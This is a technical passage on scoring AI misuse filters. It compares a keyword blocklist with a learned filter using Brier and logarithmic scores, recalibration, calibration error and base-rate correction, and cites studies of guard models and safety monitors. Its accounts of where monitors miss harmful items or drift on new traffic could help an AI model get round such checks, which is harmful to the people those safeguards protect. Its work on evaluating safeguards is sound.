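Suppose the developer reviews anything scored above 0.05, blocks anything above 0.50 and gives both thresholds a weight of 1. The learned filter blocks its top group and sends the 200 requests scored at 0.10 to review, for a total of 70.0 points. The blocklist has no review option and totals 75.3 points. If the blocking threshold had more than 1.42 times the weight of the review threshold, the blocklist would have the lower total.

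It helps to report separately how much misses and false alarms each add to a filter's score. Taggart and colleagues compared two systems for heavy-rain warnings at 110 places in New South Wales, counting a miss as three false alarms. The average scores were almost equal, at 0.0072 and 0.0074, but misses contributed 0.0061 to the first and 0.0036 to the second. Two filters with equal totals could differ just as much in how many attacks they let through.

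Another approach treats each decision as a range of probabilities. With a threshold of 0.10, a pass means "between 0 and 0.10" and a block means "between 0.10 and 1". Applying the Brier score to the midpoints, 0.05 and 0.55, can favor the wrong decision. A request with a 20% risk is closer to 0.05, so passing it would get the better expected score even though the developer wants it blocked. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, proved that midpoint scoring is proper only if all the ranges are equally wide. They simulated forecasters who tried to get the best midpoint score from real rain forecasts made 12 hours ahead. These forecasters gave the wrong range 5% of the time at Heathrow Airport and 11.5% at Perth, though this barely changed their measured skill.

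Mitchell and Ferro derive a proper version of the Brier score, (y − a)(y − b), where a and b are the ends of the range and y is the outcome. With one threshold, this gives θ for a false alarm and 1 − θ for a miss, the same as the cost at a threshold. With two thresholds, the weights depend on the widths of the ranges. For thresholds of 0.05 and 0.50, the weights are 0.50 and 0.95, and the blocklist wins by 50.0 to 53.0. Equal weights gave the opposite result, so a developer who uses this formula should check that its weights match the real costs.

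### Telling the rule writers the threshold

A learned filter can adapt to a new threshold immediately, but someone has to rewrite a blocklist. Suppose the people writing a blocklist had considered another term that would catch 10 more misuse requests but also block 40 more benign ones. Adding it would raise the cost from 27.5 to 42.5 at θ = 0.50, but lower it from 47.8 to 40.3 at θ = 0.05. If they had been asked to treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, they would be right to leave the term out, but their blocklist would then score worse in a test at θ = 0.05 than if they had included it.

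A test of rule writing is fair only if the rule writers know the threshold before they start. Meteorologists have long had a similar principle. In 1985, Murphy and Daan wrote of giving forecasters a "directive" and choosing a measure that fits it. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (Taggart and Loveday, 2026) gives the example of a directive to forecast an event when its probability exceeds a stated threshold. A score is *consistent* with a directive if following the directive gives the best expected score.

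*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a well-informed forecaster can lose to a constant forecast when the forecaster doesn't know which score will be used. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, a statistician who knew how the prices arose forecast the true average each day, while a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist had the slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who was told to expect absolute error would have scored 0.86. Gneiting concludes that forecasters need to know either the score or the quantity they should report.

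Some common measures imply a threshold without stating it. One is hit rate minus false-alarm rate. Taggart and colleagues point out that the best strategy under this measure is to flag anything riskier than the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, a miss therefore counts as much as 99 false alarms, and the learned filter scores 0.78 to the blocklist's 0.50. The best decision on the same request would also change with the base rate. The F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, has a threshold that depends on the filter's own performance. By a formula that Loveday and colleagues give for a closely related measure, that threshold is 0.32 for the blocklist and 0.30 for the learned filter when it blocks its top group.

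If nobody recorded the threshold for an existing blocklist, it can't be reliably inferred from the blocklist's mistakes. Five false alarms and 50 misses might suggest that the authors thought a false alarm was ten times as bad as a miss, which implies a threshold of 0.91. Taggart and colleagues found that inferring the threshold from this ratio is badly biased, even for perfectly calibrated forecasts. A method from signal detection theory did better in their simulations, and it gives 0.69 for the blocklist. But it assumes that the authors ranked requests on a single scale of suspicion, with bell-shaped distributions for misuse and benign requests, and a list of forbidden terms may not work that way.

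For a developer whose error costs change often, a learned filter's ability to adapt to a new threshold is a real advantage, and telling the blocklist's writers the threshold in advance hides it. The old blocklist should then be tested at the new threshold, because it is the one the developer would actually have. This test measures how well each filter works after a change of policy, but not whether rules written for the new policy would have done worse than the learned filter.

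### Matching the false-alarm rate

Many evaluations avoid stating a cost of error by comparing hit rates at the same false-alarm rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of filters for malicious prompts, reports hit rates at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The paper's reason is that most real prompts are benign, so even a modest false-alarm rate can make a safeguard unusable.

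In the shared example, the blocklist raises 5 false alarms in 9,900 benign requests. To match that rate, the learned filter can block only an eighth of its top group, chosen at random because all 100 requests in the group have the same score. That gives 5 false alarms and 7.5 hits on average, compared with the blocklist's 50 hits. A filter with finer scores at the top might do better.

This comparison strongly favours the blocklist, because it uses the one setting the blocklist's designers chose. It also makes the learned filter block only some of the requests in the top group. That makes little sense, because those requests are all equally risky and a developer would normally block all of them or none.

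Matching the learned filter's false-alarm rate has the opposite effect. The learned filter gets 60 hits and 40 false alarms when it blocks its whole top group. The blocklist can reach 40 false alarms only by randomly blocking some of the items it would otherwise pass, which raises its hits from 50 to about 50.2. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the learned filter gets about 67 hits and the blocklist gets 50.5.

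Comparing the filters at a matched rate is fair when the rate comes from a real limit that applies to both, such as the number of innocent users a company is willing to block. The developer should set that limit before seeing either filter's results and tell the rule writers what it is, so they can use all of it.

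## Giving the blocklist probabilities from its record

The third approach uses the blocklist's past results to assign a probability of misuse to a block and to a pass. A block becomes 0.909, the blocklist's precision, and a pass becomes 0.0050, its false omission rate. Replacing a filter's outputs with the misuse frequencies observed among items that received those outputs is called *recalibration*. Any proper scoring rule can then score these probabilities.

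| Output | Requests | Misuse | Probability | Total Brier penalty | Total logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 55 | 50 | 0.909 | 4.5 | 16.8 |
| Pass | 9,945 | 50 | 0.0050 | 49.7 | 314.5 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | | 54.3 | 331.3 |

Dividing by 10,000 gives a Brier score of 0.0054 and a logarithmic score of 0.0331. Small differences in the sums here and below are due to rounding.

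The learned filter must be recalibrated in the same way, but its scores already match its record. Of the 100 requests it scored at 0.60, for example, 60 were misuse. Recalibration changes only its lowest score, from 0.0006 to 0.00061, so its Brier score stays at 0.0062 and its logarithmic score at 0.0258. The blocklist therefore has the better Brier score and the learned filter has the better logarithmic score, although both scoring rules are strictly proper and both filters are calibrated.

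### Why the two rules disagree

Separating the penalties for misuse from those for benign requests shows where the disagreement comes from.

| | Brier, misuse | Brier, benign | Logarithmic, misuse | Logarithmic, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated blocklist | 49.9 | 4.4 | 269.4 | 61.9 |
| Learned filter | 45.5 | 16.4 | 182.9 | 75.5 |

Under both rules, the learned filter does better than the blocklist on misuse and worse on benign requests. Its Brier total is about 4 points lower on misuse and 12 higher on benign requests, while its logarithmic total is 87 lower and 14 higher. A misuse request that the blocklist passed at 0.0050 adds 0.99 to the Brier total, and one that the learned filter scored at 0.10 adds 0.81. The logarithmic penalties are 5.3 and 2.3, so the logarithmic rule gives far more credit for assigning misuse a somewhat higher probability.

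Nearly all of the learned filter's logarithmic lead comes from telling apart risks of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,640 among requests outside its top group. Suppose the developer recorded only whether a request was in the top group, and recalibrated the two outcomes to 0.60 and 0.0040. The filter's logarithmic total would rise from 258.3 to 327.7, barely better than the blocklist's 331.3, while its Brier total would rise by only 2 points, to 63.8. The finer distinctions are useful to a developer who sends the 1-in-10 requests to a reviewer, but make little difference to one who blocks the top group and ignores the rest.

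The same disagreement appears in the *ROC curve*, which plots a filter's hit rate against its false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. Dimitriadis and colleagues proved that the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasts cross as many times as their Murphy diagrams do. Here both pairs cross once. The blocklist does better at very low false-alarm rates and high thresholds, and the learned filter does better on the other side of the crossing. Recalibration can't remove this kind of crossing, because it reflects what each filter can distinguish.

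### The correlation behind the Brier score

After recalibration, a blocklist's Brier score depends on only two quantities: the base rate, and the correlation between its flags and the outcomes. The proof starts from a standard decomposition, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives step by step. Suppose a share w of the requests receives the stated probability p, and a share q of those requests is misuse. As in the earlier proof that the Brier score is strictly proper, their average penalty is

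(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Adding up over all the outputs, with r for the base rate, gives

Brier score = Σw(p − q)² − Σw(q − r)² + r(1 − r).

The first term, *reliability*, measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The second, *resolution*, measures how far those frequencies spread around the base rate. The last is the score from always forecasting the base rate. Recalibration sets p equal to q, which removes the first term and leaves the other two unchanged.

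A blocklist has only two outputs. If it blocks a share b of the requests, and D is its precision minus its false omission rate, the resolution simplifies to b(1 − b)D². The correlation between flag and outcome, written φ and also called the Matthews correlation coefficient, satisfies

φ² = b(1 − b)D² / (r(1 − r)).

The resolution is therefore r(1 − r)φ², and the recalibrated Brier score is

r(1 − r)(1 − φ²).

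In the example, φ is 0.67 and φ² is 0.45, so the score is 0.0099 × 0.55 = 0.0054. The blocklist's skill score relative to the constant forecast is φ², or 0.45, compared with 0.375 for the learned filter.

*Evaluation* (2020) gives a more intuitive form of φ², (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × (precision − false omission rate). When misuse is rare and the filter is reasonably precise, the subtracted rates are tiny, so φ² is close to hit rate times precision. For the blocklist, that is 0.50 × 0.909, or about 0.45. A developer can use this shortcut to see how much precision the blocklist could lose before its Brier score became worse than the learned filter's. With its 50 hits unchanged, the blocklist would still score better with up to 15 false alarms, which would lower its precision to 77%. With 0/1 coding, the limit would be 11 false alarms.

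Meteorologists use a related formula for forecasts that have not been recalibrated. The documentation of climpred, a software library for checking climate predictions, gives Murphy's version, in which skill equals the squared correlation minus two squared bias terms. One bias arises because the forecasts have the wrong average, and the other because they vary too much or too little for their correlation with the outcome. For the 0/1-coded blocklist, the skill is 0.4516 − 0.0020 − 0.0051 = 0.4444. Recalibration removes both deductions, so Murphy and Epstein interpret the squared correlation as potential rather than actual skill in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*.

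The unsquared φ can mislead if one filter is coded and the other is calibrated. *SoftMCC* (Canay, 2026) extends the Matthews correlation to probabilities, with a measure that equals φ for yes-or-no predictions and the Brier skill score for perfectly calibrated probabilities. On this measure, the coded blocklist would get 0.67 and the recalibrated blocklist 0.45, although they contain the same information. Comparing 0.67 with the learned filter's 0.375 would greatly exaggerate the blocklist's advantage.

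### Isotonic regression and the three parts of a score

A blocklist's two outputs are easy to recalibrate, but a learned filter may give 10,000 requests 10,000 different scores, so each score occurs only once and has no record to estimate a probability from. Analysts often sort the scores into bins and calculate the share of misuse in each. The result depends on where they draw the boundaries. According to a review quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues, this freedom "enables the analyst to fudge results".

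*Isotonic regression* chooses the groups automatically, assuming only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The usual method sorts the requests by score and starts with each request's outcome, 1 or 0, as its estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the one after it, the method merges the two groups and gives every request in them their average outcome. It continues until the estimates never fall as the score rises. Suppose six requests, from lowest score to highest, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second estimate is higher than the third, so they merge at 1/2. That is still higher than the fourth, so all three merge at 1/3. The final probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1.

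For the blocklist, isotonic regression returns the observed share of misuse among blocked requests and among passed requests. If the share were higher among passed requests, the regression would merge the two groups and give every request the base rate.

Dimitriadis and colleagues use the recalibrated probabilities to split any proper score into three parts:

score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

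*Miscalibration* is how much recalibration improves the score. *Discrimination* is how much better the recalibrated forecast scores than a constant forecast of the base rate, and *uncertainty* is the constant forecast's own score. These terms extend the reliability, resolution and base-rate terms of the earlier decomposition to other scoring rules. Their values for the shared example, with penalties totalled over the 10,000 requests, are as follows.

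| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/1-coded blocklist, Brier | 0.7 | 44.7 | 99.0 | 55.0 |
| Learned filter, Brier | 0.0 | 37.2 | 99.0 | 61.8 |
| 0/1-coded blocklist, logarithmic | infinite | 228.7 | 560.0 | infinite |
| Learned filter, logarithmic | 0.0 | 301.7 | 560.0 | 258.3 |

The blocklist's infinite penalty is entirely miscalibration, caused by coding its decisions as probabilities of 0 and 1. Its discrimination is finite and is worth comparing.

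The split can also show that recalibration would change a ranking. The Korean solar-flare forecasts that beat Trinity College Dublin's on the Brier score were better calibrated, with a miscalibration of 0.007 against 0.034, but Dublin's had more discrimination, at 0.052 against 0.035. Recalibrating both would put Dublin ahead, with a Brier score of about 0.16 against 0.18. For stronger flares, which occurred on 3.5% of days, a forecast that issued only 0s and 1s had the best Brier score of the 17 compared, by a wide margin, but its logarithmic score was infinite. A yes-or-no system can therefore beat probability forecasts on the Brier score with real data as well as in an invented example.

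### The same treatment for rival weather models

Gneiting and colleagues used recalibration to compare AI and physics-based weather models more fairly. Each model forecasts a single number, such as a temperature, which they convert into a probability distribution. To do this, they apply a form of isotonic regression to the model's past forecasts and outcomes, which never lets a higher forecast shift the distribution downwards. They then score the distributions with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which adds up Brier scores for the events "the value is at most z" over every possible z. They call the average score *potential CRPS* because it measures how well a model could do after ideal recalibration.

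In their simulation, four forecasters summarized the same hidden weather state in different ways. The results show what the method doesn't account for. Lower values are better in every column.

| Forecast reported | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | 90% quantile loss | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weather state itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean outcome | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
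| Median outcome | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90th percentile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Each of the first three measures gives the best score to the forecaster who reported the matching summary. Potential CRPS gives all four the same score, because any of the forecasts can be converted into any other without changing the order. When the same four forecasts were used to predict the square of the outcome, the 90th percentile scored best on all of the first three measures, only because its numbers were larger, and the four forecasts again tied on potential CRPS.

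They then tested real models on WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark with forecasts for 2020. GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, beat both the leading European physics-based model and another AI model, Pangu-Weather, on air pressure, temperature and wind speed at every range tested, from one to ten days. In this comparison, all three models started from the same type of data and were checked against the same record of the weather. When the AI models started from a different dataset, the ranking for temperature depended on which dataset was treated as the truth.

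For the European model, potential CRPS was also close to the actual score of the operational forecasts built around that model. It was slightly better than the actual score one day ahead and worse at seven and ten days, when the operational system had extra information.

The method transfers directly to safety filters, except that a blocklist's output is coarser than a temperature forecast. Recalibration can use the fine ordering of forecasts such as 21.3 degrees, but it can't distinguish one blocklist pass from another.

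### Finer outputs from rules

Some filters that return only decisions compute a finer score internally. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) consider a classifier that reveals only whether its score is above a threshold the tester chooses. They query each item once, at a random threshold. Doubling each answer's loss at its threshold and averaging gives an unbiased but somewhat noisier estimate of the Brier score. For a language model asked to answer A or B, the tester can move the threshold with an API setting that raises or lowers the chance of one answer. A blocklist has no hidden score, so it would give the same answer at every threshold, and the method would return its error rate, just as 0/1 coding does.

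A blocklist can show which rule matched. If the 55 blocks in the example came from three rules, each rule could have its own probability.

| Rule | Blocks | Misuse | Observed share | Smoothed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| B | 20 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

The observed shares are risky for rules that seldom fire. Rule A has never been wrong, so it gets a probability of 1, and its first false alarm would make the logarithmic score infinite. Rule C's 0.60 is based on only five cases. The last column smooths the shares by adding ten imaginary blocks to each rule's record, at the blocklist's overall precision of 0.909. A rule with a long record stays close to its observed share, while a new rule starts near that overall precision. The choice of ten is a judgement, which the developer can check on earlier data.

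With the smoothed shares, the penalties for blocks fall from 4.5 to 4.0 on the Brier score and from 16.8 to 13.1 on the logarithmic score. The gain is small because most of the blocklist's penalty comes from passes. Even perfect knowledge of which blocks were correct would leave a logarithmic total of 314.5, well above the learned filter's 258.3. To match the learned filter on that score, the blocklist would need rules that separate riskier passes from safer ones, such as a list of mildly suspicious terms that it logs but doesn't block.

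Florian, Henderson and Ngai faced the same problem with a different kind of rule list in *Coaxing Confidences from an Old Friend*. Their system divided sentences into phrases by giving each word an initial label, then applying an ordered list of rules that could change it. To get probabilities, they grouped words to which the same rules had applied and counted the correct labels in each group. They split a group by a rule only if both parts had more than five examples, and they smoothed the results so that no label had a probability of zero.

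No rule ever changed many of the words, so they fell into a few very large groups with a single probability each, just as all inputs the blocklist passes share one probability. Florian and colleagues divided these groups further with a standard decision-tree method. On separate test sentences, the resulting probabilities had a cross-entropy (the logarithmic score, here in base 2) of 0.258, compared with 0.347 for the better of two versions of C4.5, a decision-tree program. Rules can therefore yield good probabilities, but in this case the result was partly due to the learned tree that split the large groups.

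Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, combine written rules with learned detectors from the start. A small neural network reads a language model's activations and estimates the probability that each of 23 elements is present, such as "threaten" or "taxation". People write the rules that combine them. The rule for tax scams, for example, requires both of those elements at some point in the conversation. A rule normally either fires or doesn't, but the authors also define a continuous score for rules that require several elements together. It is the geometric mean of the elements' probabilities:

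score = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ)^(1/k).

Two elements at 0.9 give a score of 0.9, but one at 0.9 and another at 0.01 give 0.09, so a single missing element lowers the score sharply. The score ranks conversations well. For nearly every rule, the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random misuse conversation scores higher than a random benign one) was close to 1.

That result doesn't make the score a probability of misuse. If two independent elements each have a probability of 0.5, the chance that both are present is 0.25, but the score is 0.5. Both elements can also be present in an innocent conversation, such as one about a stern letter from a tax office. With its ordinary yes-or-no rules, GAVEL wrongly flagged 8.8% of conversations from one public collection of everyday dialogue and 0.8% from another. Its continuous scores should be recalibrated in the same way as any learned filter's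 before they are compared under a proper scoring rule.

### Scoring a blocklist plus a calibrator

A critic could object that recalibration changes the system being scored. The developer deployed only a list of forbidden terms, but the analyst scores that list together with a table that converts its outputs into probabilities. The table depends on labelled examples that the people who wrote the rules may never have had.

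The objection is correct about what receives the score, but the calibrator contributes less than it might seem. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) defines a classifier's calibration error as the largest reduction in expected penalty that relabelling its outputs could achieve. The rest of the penalty is *refinement error*, which no relabelling can reduce. In the example, the calibrator does not help identify which passed requests are misuse, and only 0.7 of the blocklist's 55 Brier points are calibration error, while 54.3 are refinement error.

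Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, show that calibrated forecasts can still miss large differences in risk. In their example, half the cases have a 90% risk and half have a 10% risk, and a forecaster gives every case 50%. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, yet their Brier score is 0.16 worse than if the forecaster had given each group its actual risk. Recovering this loss requires an output that retains more information. For a blocklist, that means different rules or more detailed outputs.

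The calibrator also doesn't change the blocklist's decisions at any threshold between 0.0050 and 0.909, the range in which the blocklist is worth using. Outside that range, the recalibrated version blocks everything or nothing. The cost at a threshold is therefore the right measure for a developer who wants to know how the blocklist would perform as it stands. Recalibration is useful for finding out how informative a block or a pass is about a request's risk, for instance when that information will be used in a later decision.

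For that purpose, the analyst needs to recalibrate both filters. Suppose a second learned filter sorts requests into the same four groups as the first but exaggerates the risks, giving scores of 0.90, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.005. Its Brier total is 81.4 and its logarithmic total is 375.4. If the analyst recalibrated only the blocklist, the blocklist would score better on both rules. Recalibrating both would lower the learned filter's totals to 61.8 and 258.3, and it would beat the blocklist by a wide margin on the logarithmic score.

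### Fitting on the test data or on earlier data

All the recalibrated scores so far use the same 10,000 requests to estimate the probabilities and to grade them. These scores measure *potential* performance, the best that a filter's outputs could have achieved on that test. To use the probabilities, a developer must estimate them before the new requests arrive. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado warn that fitting a calibrator on data already used for training can make calibration look too good. They recommend separate data or *cross-fitting*, in which the analyst divides the data into parts and calibrates each part using only the others.

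Fitting the probabilities on the test data improves the score of a filter with many outputs more than that of a filter with few. If the probabilities come from an earlier batch of the same size and kind, estimation error adds about q(1 − q) Brier points per output on average, where q is the output's true share of misuse. This adds up to less than 0.1 points for the blocklist's two outputs and about 0.3 for the learned filter's four, too little to matter here. But with thousands of distinct scores, isotonic regression can create many small groups that fit the test data by chance. The same can happen with a blocklist that has a separate probability for each rule. If each of its 55 blocks came from a different rule, fitting on the test data would give each of those rules a probability of 0 or 1, and the blocks would have no penalty.

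*Temperature scaling*, a recalibration method that Berta and colleagues also describe, stretches or shrinks all of a classifier's scores with a single adjustable number. This makes it less likely to fit noise, but it can't correct every kind of error. In a fair comparison, both filters get the same earlier data, and the evaluators choose the recalibration method before anyone sees the test results.

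Earlier data can contain too few labelled passes to estimate the false omission rate reliably. In the example, labelling 55 blocks is enough to calculate the precision, but a random sample of 1,000 passes would contain only five misuse requests on average, and about one sample in eight would contain two or fewer. If the developer found two and gave each pass a misuse probability of 0.002, the blocklist's logarithmic total would rise from 331 to 347, while its Brier total would rise by only 0.1.

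The blocklist's record may also change. Suppose that in the previous month it blocked 60 of 10,000 requests, 45 of them misuse, and passed 30 misuse requests. The probability of misuse would then be 0.75 for a block and 0.0030 for a pass. Applied to this month's requests, those probabilities give a Brier total of 55.7, compared with a potential 54.3, and a logarithmic total of 341.4, compared with a potential 331.3. Plain 0/1 coding does slightly better on the Brier score, with a total of 55.0.

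## Whether the filters' probabilities hold at the real rate of misuse

Month-to-month changes in the record are usually small compared with the gap between a benchmark and live traffic. Many safety benchmarks contain about as many harmful items as benign ones, while misuse may make up 1% of real requests or less. A probability that is right on such a benchmark can be far too high in use, whether it comes from a learned filter's score or a blocklist's precision. Many learned filters also produce scores that don't match the observed frequencies even on the benchmark.

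### Reading a score from a language model

Many learned filters are themselves language models. A developer shows the model a text and asks it to answer (A) to flag it or (B) to leave it alone. Before answering, the model computes a number called a logit for every token it could produce next. The score uses only the logits of the two permitted answers:

score = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B)).

If the logits are 5 for (A) and 3 for (B), the score is 0.88. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same calculation for guard models, which are language models trained to judge safety. Their answers may be "safe" and "unsafe", or "yes" and "no".

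The score measures how strongly the model favors one answer over the other, and the formula doesn't tie that to how often similar texts are misuse. The score can even depend on which letter stands for which answer. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested a small general-purpose model, OLMo-2-7B, on descriptions of moral and immoral actions. The model missed 80% of the immoral actions and wrongly flagged 3% of the moral ones. When Hu swapped the letters, the model missed 2% and wrongly flagged 73%.

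Training with the logarithmic score pushes a filter towards calibration, but only on data like its training data. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, note that most modern classifiers are well calibrated on the examples they learned from, but that calibration on those examples is a poor guide to calibration on new ones.

Some learned filters give scores that are barely more informative than a blocklist's decisions. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict were at 0 or 1. When Na allowed the guard to flag only 1% of benign items, it kept about a tenth of its hit rate, because so few scores lay between 0 and 1. Other filters give graded scores that aren't meant as probabilities. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*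 (2026), a language model rates text from 0 to 100, and "calibration" means choosing the rating at which to raise an alarm.

### What tests of calibration have found

Most of these tests report the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. A filter's confidence is the probability it gives to its own decision, so a score of 0.10 means 90% confidence that the item is benign. The analyst sorts the items into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct decisions:

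ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |share correct − average confidence|.

A filter that is always 95% confident and right 80% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15. Liu and colleagues tested nine safety filters on 12 benchmarks and found that most were overconfident. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 for judging prompts and 0.114 for judging responses.

Hu combined seven benchmarks into one test, with about 200 items from each and nearly equal numbers of harmful and benign ones. The main comparison covered six general-purpose models and four guards. The general-purpose models gave these results:

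| Model | Error rate | ECE | Logarithmic score | Fitted temperature | ECE afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 0.127 | 0.730 | 2.7 | 0.048 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 0.168 | 1.506 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 0.195 | 2.441 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 0.197 | 1.263 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 0.368 | 1.422 | 9.0 | 0.118 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (unranked) | 13.6% | 0.126 | 1.534 | 5.9 | 0.038 |

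On a balanced test, a constant forecast of 50% has a logarithmic score of 0.693. Five of the six models made far fewer mistakes than a coin toss would, but all six scored worse than 0.693 because they assigned too high a probability to their wrong answers.

Temperature scaling corrects much of this miscalibration. It divides the difference between the two logits by a temperature T. With T = 2.7, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.85, and with T = 9.0 it becomes 0.62. When Hu fitted T on half of the items and tested it on the other half, the ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Dividing by T never moves a score across 0.50, so the filter's decisions at that threshold stay the same, which also limits what the method can correct. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of benign items and had the largest calibration error after scaling, probably because its scores needed to shift downwards as well as become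 less extreme.

The four guards raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models and were better calibrated. On benchmarks that didn't overlap with their known training data, their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, while the general-purpose models missed 18% on average. Many of ShieldGemma's misses involved harms outside its policy, which covers only four types.

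A guard that classifies well can still be poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards, including the paper's own, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard 8B was the best at ranking harmful items above benign ones, but it came eighth on expected calibration error (ECE), with 0.138. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE, at 0.088, and the best Brier and logarithmic scores. It estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then turns the ratio into a score, rather than predicting a verdict directly.

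### Why calibration error can't pick the better filter

In the shared example, a constant forecast of 1% has an ECE of zero, because it gives each request a 99% probability of being benign and 99% of requests are benign. The learned filter's ECE is also almost zero. The 0/1-coded blocklist has an ECE of 0.0055, which equals its error rate because its confidence is always 100%. By this measure, a forecast that never identifies misuse scores better than the blocklist and about as well as the learned filter.

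Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration measures should not be used to choose between systems. A somewhat miscalibrated filter can be far more useful than a calibrated one that can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a proper score measures both calibration and discrimination. They would use calibration measures only to help a developer decide whether recalibration is worth the effort, and for that they prefer the miscalibration term of a proper score.

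Models with similar ECEs can have very different error rates and logarithmic scores. Two of Hu's models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B, have almost identical ECEs, but the first has less than half the error rate of the second and twice its logarithmic score. In Lek and colleagues' comparison, Llama Guard 4 has a slightly better ECE than Qwen3Guard 8B (0.127 against 0.138) but a much worse logarithmic score (1.69 against 0.48). A few confident mistakes can dominate a logarithmic score but barely affect ECE.

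### Correcting for the base rate

Suppose a filter is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark with equal numbers of misuse and benign requests. Among the requests it scores at 0.90, there are nine misuse requests for every benign one. In traffic with 1% misuse, benign requests outnumber misuse by 99 to 1. If the filter scores misuse and benign requests as it did on the benchmark, those scored at 0.90 now include nine misuse requests for every 99 benign ones, so the probability of misuse is 9/108, or about 0.083.

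The general rule uses odds, p/(1 − p), in place of probabilities:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate / odds of the old base rate).

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula for medical predictions, where developers often train on data that is more balanced than the data in a clinic. A developer can also move the threshold instead of changing the scores. If the base rate is 1% and the filter is meant to block requests with more than a 10% chance of misuse, it should block only those it scored above 0.917 on the balanced scale.

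The blocklist's precision also depends on the base rate of misuse. At a 1% base rate, it makes ten hits for every false alarm, so its precision is 0.909. At 0.1%, benign requests are about ten times as common relative to misuse. If the blocklist's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, it makes about one false alarm per hit, and its precision falls to 0.50. Its false omission rate falls from 0.0050 to 0.0005. The blocklist is then worth using only for thresholds below about 0.50, instead of 0.909.

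Temperature scaling can't correct for the base rate, because it only multiplies the logarithm of the odds, while the correction adds a constant to it (−4.6 when going from 50% misuse to 1%). An overconfident filter needs both adjustments, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) recommends calibrating such classifiers first. The order matters a lot for extreme scores. Correcting a raw score of 0.99 for a 1% base rate gives 0.50. If the filter needs a temperature of 9.0, as Llama-3.1-8B did, scaling first and then correcting gives 0.017. LLaDA-Guard also needs the base-rate correction, because the formula that turns its ratio into a probability assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

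### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that only the proportion of misuse has changed, and that requests within each class look the same as before. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this "prior probability shift" and distinguishes it from other changes in which the correction gives the wrong answer.

A fall in the base rate of misuse can leave the old scores correct. Suppose a company adds a customer-service product, and most of the new requests are about late deliveries. The base rate falls because questions about toxic chemicals become a smaller share of traffic, but each of those questions is as likely to be misuse as before. A score of 0.60 on one of them still means a 60% chance of misuse, and correcting for a fall in the base rate from 1% to 0.1% would wrongly reduce it to 0.13. A developer can check whether the scores need correction by labelling a sample of new requests.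 They don't if the share of misuse at each score has stayed the same, but they do if the hit and false-alarm rates have stayed the same instead.

A filter's hit rate and false-alarm rate often both change when it is used on different prompts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested several monitors set to flag 1% of benign prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, they flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of benign prompts from another collection, LMSYS-Chat. If the blocklist's false-alarm rate rose by the same factors, its precision at a 0.1% base rate of misuse would fall from 0.50 to between 0.22 and 0.33. Its hit rate would fall if the new misuse involved terms that weren't on the list.

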